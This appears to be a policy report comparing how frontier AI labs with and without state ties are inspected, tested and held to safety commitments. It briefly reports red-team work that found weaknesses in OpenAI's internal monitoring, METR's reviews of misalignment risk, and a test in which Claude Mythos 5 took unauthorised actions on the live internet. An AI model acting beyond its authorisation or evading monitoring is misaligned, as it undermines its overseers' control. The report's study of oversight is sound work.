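Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

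METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could therefore warn readers of the public report against trusting the monitoring too much, even though the examples stayed private.

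METR had much more access for a second review, on AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

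METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers could at least tell that evidence was missing, whereas a government can classify even the fact that a test took place.

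In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but METR has published findings that a lab wouldn't welcome. In a May 2026 review, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

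Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree. A more independent evaluator would face the same problem. Other researchers can judge between evaluators only if they can see the evidence too. In classified work they would have to accept one evaluator's opinion, or might not even hear it.

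Evaluators have gained access to several labs that also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Similar work on a military system would require security clearances, the Pentagon's permission and a secure place to work, and the Pentagon would decide what the evaluators could publish. The Pentagon might also worry about the evaluators' own security. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

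### The NSA's review of new models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders several agencies to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers can volunteer for review.

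The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The review is voluntary, but TechTarget suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. If so, labs with such contracts would be more likely to face inspection.

The NSA has the clearances and much of the expertise to inspect a state lab, but it has a conflict of interest. Its job includes breaking into foreign computer systems, so its director could correctly judge that a model is dangerous and still want the lab to build a more powerful one.

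The order also gives the public little information. The tests are classified, the agencies share results with developers "as appropriate", and nobody has to publish anything. The tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order doesn't mention CAISI and provides only for consultation with the Commerce Secretary, through the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed the incident. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A government body can publish bad news about a lab it doesn't own. But the institute relies on labs to give it unreleased models, and it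 would need American permission to test a classified American one. It also belongs to a government department, so British ministers might be less keen to publish if the lab were their own.

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Once it had the staff and equipment, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would test what each model could do, check its safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't block a release. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty.

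Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concludes that CAISI would work more like a well-funded team of testers than a gatekeeper. The deadline would also weaken the check just when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing the model's release automatically. In a rival plan that Anthropic published eight days later, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

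OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify private organisations that would assess labs periodically. Separately, large labs would hire an independent auditor every year. Khan questions the need for so many private assessors. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors might start work sooner, wouldn't take money from the company they were assessing, and would have easier access to the classified information that helps in judging some risks, such as biological weapons.

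Khan also sees problems with relying on CAISI. It would have to hire people from the labs and pay them less than the labs do. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods together with the companies it will test, so the companies could influence what counts as dangerous. CAISI's staff would need more clearances, and other agencies don't yet have a good way to send CAISI classified data. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may make sense as the number of models grows.

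Khan's case for government assessors is strong for a lab without state ties. It is weaker for a lab that sells to the government or belongs to it, because the assessors would work for the lab's customer or owner. Private assessors wouldn't automatically be better, since a state-owned lab would pay them with state money. For such a lab, who chooses the assessors and who can dismiss them matters more than whether they are government or private. OpenAI's plan also has a gap for military work, because CAISI evaluates models before public release, and a model built only for the Pentagon would never need that evaluation. The periodic assessments might still cover it.

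### Inspectors general, the GAO and Congress

A state contract subjects a lab to official watchdogs that have little or no power over labs without state ties. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine how officials use a model, interview staff and subpoena a contractor's documents. Inspectors general have security clearances and often publish their findings with the secret parts removed. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on how well officials monitored and managed the contracts for Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse military images. Auditors are more used to assessing contract management than whether a model behaves safely.

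Inspectors general can usually investigate classified work, but the defense secretary can halt an investigation that involves military plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

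The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The GAO can examine the Pentagon's records and many of its contractors' records. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award was a prototype agreement outside the normal purchasing rules, but such agreements must still generally give the GAO access if they are worth more than $5 million. This access covers only the work under the agreement.

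In 2023 the GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. The GAO can find that sort of failure without testing a model, but it would probably have to borrow or hire specialists to find out whether a classified model was dangerous. It also can't sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, so it would have trouble investigating how the NSA used Mythos if the NSA refused to cooperate.

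Congressional committees can question both a lab that works for the government and the agency that hired it. They can also subpoena private labs. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face. When a lab works for the government, Congress can also cut the programme's budget or attach conditions to it, and the intelligence committees can demand classified briefings.

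Those briefings usually reach only a few members and staff, most of whom couldn't judge a model's test results. They can't easily ask an outside expert, and the majority party generally decides whether to issue a subpoena. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Senator Mike Gravel could read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into the record in 1971. But a member who did this could lose access to further secrets, so it is a last resort.

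### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It doesn't cover private labs, but a lab's contract with the Pentagon creates records there that journalists can request, such as the contract itself, test results and complaints. Agencies can withhold properly classified records and companies' confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to show that disclosing such business information would cause it substantial competitive harm. A request about Claude Gov might produce a price and a start date but not a list of risk scores.

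The Freedom of Information Act would apply to a lab that Congress turned into an agency, but a 5 percent government stake would not make OpenAI subject to it. The act also covers corporations that the government controls, so a requester could argue that it applied to a lab half owned by the government under Senator Sanders's bill. The outcome would depend on how much control the government had. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the American Red Cross, despite its close ties to the government, because the government didn't control its operations. At national laboratories such as Argonne, the act can cover a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property.

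Public ownership can give citizens a legal right to documents that a private lab could refuse to hand over. This right is most useful for unclassified work. Agencies often take months or years to answer a difficult request, and by then the model may be out of use.

### Secrecy without public ownership

A private lab can share a secret with the government even if the government owns no part of the lab. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

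The labs have good reasons for this. Criminals or foreign governments could use the methods, and organisations need time to switch to newer cryptography without the same weaknesses. Both labs plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. But the public can't check their assurance that there is no immediate threat, or find out how long officials have known. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets.

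The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The US government has mixed interests, because the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It might have gained from keeping the weaknesses secret, but on 2 December it publicly urged a faster switch to the newer standards.

The table compares who can see, judge and publish under each kind of tie.

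| Tie | Who can see the model and its records | Who can judge its safety | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab without government work | Its own staff, and evaluators it lets in | Its own staff and the evaluators | The lab; evaluators, subject to its redactions; anyone who tests a public model |
| Private lab with a classified contract | The Pentagon and its hosting companies; the lab sees the model before delivery but not how the military uses it | The Pentagon's testers; the lab can judge the model but not its use | The Pentagon; inspectors general, the GAO and committees, without the secret parts |
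| Lab with a minority state stake | As for a private lab, unless the state negotiates more | As for a private lab, plus any advisers the state hires | As for a private lab |
| Lab dependent on public grants or computing power | The lab, plus the funder as far as the grant conditions allow | The lab, and the funder if it has specialists | The lab, the funder and auditors who follow the public money |
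| US government agency or national laboratory | Its staff, its department, official watchdogs and Congress | Its staff and any specialists the watchdogs bring in | The department and the watchdogs; requesters can publish what they obtain |
| Foreign state-owned lab | Its staff and its government | Its staff and whomever its government allows in | Its government decides, except for tests of public models |

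Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, whoever owns the lab. Researchers don't need permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government to examine a model DeepSeek has released for download, and they can examine it more closely than a closed American model. But they can learn little from the weights about how the lab trained the model, and nothing about a separate version it might make for the Chinese army.

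### Could CAISI test a lab that its government partly owned?

A government stake in OpenAI would raise doubts about whether officials would publish a bad result from CAISI's tests, though it wouldn't make CAISI any worse at testing models. CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and through him to the president, whose administration has been discussing the stake.

A president who had announced the deal as a success would not want a government report calling the company's next model unsafe. We can't tell from CAISI's published record whether it would resist political pressure of this kind, because some of its best-known assessments concern Chinese models. When it published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Lutnick used the results to warn Americans against relying on foreign AI. It would be much better evidence of independence if CAISI published a harsh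 report on an American lab over the secretary's objections.

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI's director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. This might help CAISI get staff and data from other agencies, but it would also bring the director closer to the officials most likely to interfere. Congress could instead give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation. The summary could follow METR's practice of disclosing whether someone has removed evidence and whether the conclusion depends on that evidence.

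Other testers would be a stronger protection than rules about the director. If CAISI published its methods before it tested a model, Britain's institute and private evaluators could run similar tests on the same version. CAISI would then find it hard to hide a serious danger, even if the government owned half the company. This wouldn't work for a model that only the Pentagon had. The GAO or a congressional committee could still bring in its own specialists with clearances, but otherwise the public would have to take the government's word that a model it partly owned and used was safe.

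## What state-backed and private labs have promised and published

Outsiders who can't inspect a lab have to judge it mostly by what it promises and publishes. They can roughly compare private labs with labs that belong to a state or depend on one by checking whether each lab has published a safety framework, whether it has published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, whether an outside body has tested its models, and whether it has dropped or missed a commitment.

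The leading American companies publish more than almost every state-backed lab and let more outsiders test their models. These companies have also dropped more commitments, partly because they made more.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the UK government, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

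Three of the 16 signatories had notable state ties: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and G42, both from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. Of these, only G42 has published a framework. At least nine of the other 13 have: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, a French signatory, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

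One of the three labs with state ties published, compared with nine of the 13 others, but these numbers are too small to prove much about the effect of state ties. The companies that published also tend to have stronger models and larger safety teams than TII.

Some companies that published a framework still struggled to keep their commitments. xAI released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before the first safety report on it. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

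### Labs in the Gulf

TII, the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, is wholly state-owned. Its best-known model, Falcon 180B, was one of the strongest that anyone could download in 2023. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) of training text. With 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens, Falcon 180B needed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4 percent of California's threshold for a frontier model. Most of TII's later models have been much smaller. TII has not published tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, although outsiders can run such tests.

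G42 has private and state shareholders, including the UAE state fund Mubadala, but hasn't published a full breakdown. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's safety framework covers biological threats and hacking, and requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. But its best-known models, such as the Arabic model Jais, are far behind the frontier, so G42 has not yet had to apply the strictest rules to a model it badly wanted to release.

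When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it received a board seat, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible use. The assurances mainly reflected American worries about technology reaching China, but they show that a foreign customer or supplier can impose obligations on a state-linked lab that its own government hasn't.

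Humain, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns, did not sign the Seoul commitments. It has no public safety framework and has published no dangerous-capability results for its Arabic model, ALLaM. ALLaM is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the missing results matter less than they would at OpenAI. They would matter a great deal if Humain used its growing supply of American chips to train a much larger model.

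### State money in Chinese labs

China has the state-backed labs closest to the frontier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, chose companies for its AI Safety Index partly by their rankings on Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers. In April 2026, Zhipu and Alibaba qualified. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it in the index for one more edition.

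Fortune (2026) reported in July that the hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. The state has a small direct stake through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which TrendForce says contributed 1 billion yuan to the June 2026 funding round. That would be about 0.3 percent of a company worth 330 billion yuan. Of the new investors, only the fund can vote its shares. Reuters could not verify these terms, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*.

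State investors have since added to that holding. DeepSeek's next funding round, of nearly $16 billion, included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, appear in registration records for the partnership that handled the investment, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the size of their stakes or whether they have voting rights.

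Other Chinese labs have taken similar money. Investment funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu in March 2025, and the company listed in Hong Kong the following January. State funds from Beijing and Shanghai have bought into Moonshot AI, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). No public record shows that the state has a controlling stake in any of the three companies.

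DeepSeek and Zhipu have published very little about severe risks. Neither has a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek's V4 or Zhipu's GLM-5. Zhipu reported how well GLM-5 finds weaknesses in software, but presented this as an achievement rather than a risk. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but both companies signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024 that included testing models for misuse.

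Zhipu may do more than it publishes. It told the institute that it has formal rules for the internal use of its models, which cover hacking, automated AI research and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). It also said that it stores all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days. But it had not commissioned any outside testing before release, so the only evidence for these statements is the company's own account.

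### The Shanghai lab's risk framework

The strongest counterexample is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute that the city government supports. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Developers judge how dangerous a model is by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible.

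The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. It found that none had crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they could change people's opinions. The researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Few private labs had published tests of so many competitors' models.

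The laboratory's Intern models are behind the frontier, and it built one of them on Alibaba's Qwen. It also cannot make DeepSeek or Zhipu adopt the framework. Its work shows that a state-backed institute in China can study extreme risks and publish its findings, at least when they don't embarrass the government.

### What Chinese registration rules require

Chinese labs' silence on extreme risks doesn't mean that they are unregulated. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the service to the public and the service could influence public opinion. The duty is the same for state-owned and private companies. The process has four main steps:

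1. The company assesses the service itself or hires an assessor, usually following a national standard.
2. It sends the results, with details of its training data and safeguards, to the regulator's provincial office.
3. Officials review the documents and may test the model themselves.
4. If the national regulator agrees, officials add the service to a public register.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including political subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should never answer. The standard is officially voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute points out that regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

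A company must pass these checks before it can lawfully launch its service. In that respect, they are stricter than California's SB 53, which doesn't require anyone's approval. Penalties under China's wider internet and data laws include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

China's rules are much weaker on catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how companies should assess them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular tests for loss of control and warns about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it isn't law. A draft Shanghai standard lists self-replication and deception as dangerous capabilities, but the tests it describes are mostly about hacking. The registration rules don't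 apply to models that labs use only for their own research, so a lab could build a dangerous model without registering it.

A Chinese lab can therefore pass a demanding legal review without having any findings on biological weapons to publish. The regulator doesn't publish the test results either, so outsiders learn that a service passed but not how well it did.

### Special management shares

A special management share is a small stake, typically 1 percent, that gives a Chinese state body unusual rights in a company. The share in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary came with a board seat. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar 1 percent stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023.

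The rights attached to the share vary by company and are rarely public. Press reports describe them as mostly influence over content, with some say over strategy and senior appointments. A state director might learn about a dangerous model before anyone outside the company and could press the board to delay it. But the share carries no duty to test models, report accidents or tell the public anything, and the director answers to the state body that appointed them.

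The state has no publicly known special management share in DeepSeek or Zhipu, although the national fund's small voting stake in DeepSeek resembles one. The internet regulator can keep either lab's service off the market without owning shares in the lab.

### Public projects in Switzerland, South Korea and the United States

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two universities behind the Swiss public model Apertus, have published its weights, training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct its training data, which is more than any leading private lab has released. They also published results on standard safety tests. They have no framework like Anthropic's or OpenAI's for stopping work on a dangerous model, but Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, is too weak to make one urgent.

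South Korea supports private companies instead of running its own lab. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to build national models with public computing power and data. The ministry wanted the models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, and it planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews.

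In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI from its contest for state-funded AI chips. Naver had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, but its entry reused part of a Chinese model, and the ministry wanted models that Korean teams had built from scratch. A government that pays for a lab's chips could require the lab to publish a safety framework in return, but in this contest independence from foreign technology mattered more.

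In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents in experiments. The department owns the programme, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed agreements to work with it. The order sets detailed requirements for security and user vetting, but does not require anyone to publish a safety framework or dangerous-capability results. The mission has not announced a general-purpose model of its own that could compete with the leading labs' models.

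### What the leading private labs publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish safety frameworks and long reports on new models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" but not "Critical" for biological and hacking risks. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning level for hacking. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 needed strong protection against people seeking help with biological weapons. xAI published some results on biology and hacking for Grok 4.1, but it did not assign the model a risk level or report any tests of automated AI research.

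Outside evaluators tested three of these models before release. The British AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and CAISI and several private evaluators also tested GPT-5.5. Google used private evaluators for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI's report names no outside tester. OpenAI and Google pay some of their testers and have the final say over what their model reports include about the results. OpenAI also acknowledged that many of its staff had begun using GPT-5.5 before the outside tests ended.

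None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had commissioned an independent review of its dangerous-capability tests for the models the institute examined. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to such a review. The index also counts research papers that could help prevent extreme harm. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Alibaba published four, while xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral published none.

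### Promises that private labs dropped

One group of broken promises directly involves state ties. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic once barred military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four changed course and sought defence work. It can be hard for a lab to check whether its remaining limits are being followed. After reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

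The same four companies also weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because it had been the first to make such a promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that pausing would not help if less careful companies kept going.

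Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports and has outsiders review some of them, which it had not promised before. These reports make it easier to see what the company is doing but don't oblige it to stop. One of the index's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic released the policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon asked for the change, and the promise Anthropic gave up was not one of the two that Hegseth wanted it to drop. Competition is a more likely explanation than Pentagon pressure. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

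On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

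In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But they would pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company can meet that condition alone, so governments would probably have to negotiate it.

### Gulf sovereign funds as shareholders

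Gulf governments own small parts of several American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. Shortly afterward, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of about $250 billion, so Humain's stake was a little over 1 percent.

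No public document shows that any of these investors can choose a lab's board or veto the release of a model. The labs' own structures would make such control difficult:

- **OpenAI:** a nonprofit foundation controls the company and has a committee that oversees safety.
- **Anthropic:** a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board.
- **xAI:** Elon Musk controls its parent company, SpaceX.
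- **Google:** its founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through special shares.

In 2024 a Mubadala company bought some of the failed crypto exchange FTX's shares in Anthropic, which carried no votes. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that a large investor could still gain some soft power because a lab might want more money from it later. He decided that Anthropic should seek Gulf investment anyway.

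Computing power may give the UAE more influence over OpenAI than its shares do. G42 is building a large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. If OpenAI came to depend on it, Emirati officials could pressure the company even without owning shares. But American export controls give Washington influence over the complex too.

### How independent reviewers rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of labs' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection and military use. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades into a score on the American university scale,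 where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), and Mistral lowest, with 0.33 (an F). DeepSeek and xAI both fell to an F from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). DeepSeek's new state shareholder can't have caused its fall, because the grade is based on evidence from before the June funding round.

The index has several weaknesses. The experts saw mostly public information, so a company that does careful work in private looks much like one that does none. The institute also takes positions on AI policy, and one indicator gives credit for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. Zhipu's chief executive was the only head of a rated company to sign it. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so small differences in score mean little. The models they examined are no longer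 the companies' best.

Zhipu, which has money from several city governments, was graded 0.88, and Alibaba, a much larger company with private and public shareholders, was graded 0.87. The Chinese labs' shared legal environment seems to explain their records better than the amount of state money in each. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, yet their grades range from 0.65 to 2.66, so a defence contract doesn't determine how much else a lab does about safety.

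*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that measures how models behave as autonomous agents. It reports large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst. This complicates comparisons by ownership, because many state-backed labs release their weights. A state-backed lab's model may do poorly because the lab released the weights, which private labs such as Mistral have also done.

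### The labs compared

The table shows the answers to the four questions for each lab. "None known" means there is no public evidence, which doesn't prove that nothing happened. The scores come from the summer 2026 index, which didn't rate any lab in the Gulf, Switzerland or South Korea.

| Lab or project | State tie | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testing | Commitment dropped or missed | Score |
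|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Abu Dhabi government owns it | None known | None known | Open to anyone, because weights are public | Missed the Seoul deadline for a framework | Not rated |
| G42 | State fund owns part; a senior official is chairman | Yes | None known | None known | None known | Not rated |
| Humain | Saudi state fund owns it | None known | None known | None known | None known | Not rated |
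| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public research institute | Yes | Yes, including for other labs' models | None known | None known | Not rated |
| Zhipu | Minority stakes of city funds | No | No | None before release | Missed the Seoul deadline for a framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | Minority stakes of state investors | No | No | CAISI, after release | None known | 0.47 (F) |
| Apertus | Public universities built it | None for extreme risks | Standard safety tests only | Open to anyone, with unusually full documentation | None known | Not rated |
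| South Korea's national models | Public computing power and data for private teams | Varies by team | Varies by team | Varies by team | None known | Not rated |
| Genesis Mission | US Department of Energy runs it | None known | None known | None known | None known | Not rated |
| OpenAI | Defence contracts; Gulf investors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military ban; pause promise weakened | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Defence contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military ban; pause promise dropped | 2.01 (C) |
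| xAI | Defence contracts; Gulf investors | Yes | Some | None known | Missed its own deadline for a framework | 0.65 (F) |
| Anthropic | Defence contracts until 2026; Gulf investors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military ban; unilateral pause promise | 2.66 (C+) |

Several state-backed labs have no broken promises in the table because they never made any promises, so the commitments column should count for less than the columns on frameworks and testing.

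Most of the state-backed labs are also far from the frontier. OpenAI tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons because they might be capable of it, and American and European laws now require much of what it publishes. TII and the Swiss universities have had less reason to run such tests. If one of them built a model as capable as OpenAI's, its record might improve, or it might face the same pressure as OpenAI to release quickly.

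The labs differ in political setting as much as in ownership. China has no law protecting AI safety whistleblowers, and its labs deal with officials more than with the public. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this partly explains why they make so few voluntary commitments. Switzerland's universities are also public bodies, but they work in a country with a free press and a strong tradition of open research. A state-owned frontier lab in a democracy would help separate the effect of ownership from that of the political system, but none exists.

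## Whether governments enforce safety rules against themselves

In the United States, cities and companies run power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same federal safety laws, so researchers can compare how well public and private owners obey the rules and whether regulators treat them alike. Researchers cannot yet make this comparison for frontier AI labs.

### Violations and penalties under two American laws

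*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. It uses federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. The comparison controls for size, earlier violations, state, and local poverty and unemployment.

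| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks a Clean Air Act rule during the year | About 1 percentage point more likely, 9 percent above the average | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator", usually of pollution limits | About 1 point more likely, 20 percent above the average | Yes |
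| Water utility's health violations per year | 0.02 more, 14 percent above the average | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more, 29 percent above the average | Yes |
| Regulator takes any punitive step against a violating power plant or hospital | Almost no difference | No |
| Regulator fines a violating power plant or hospital | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
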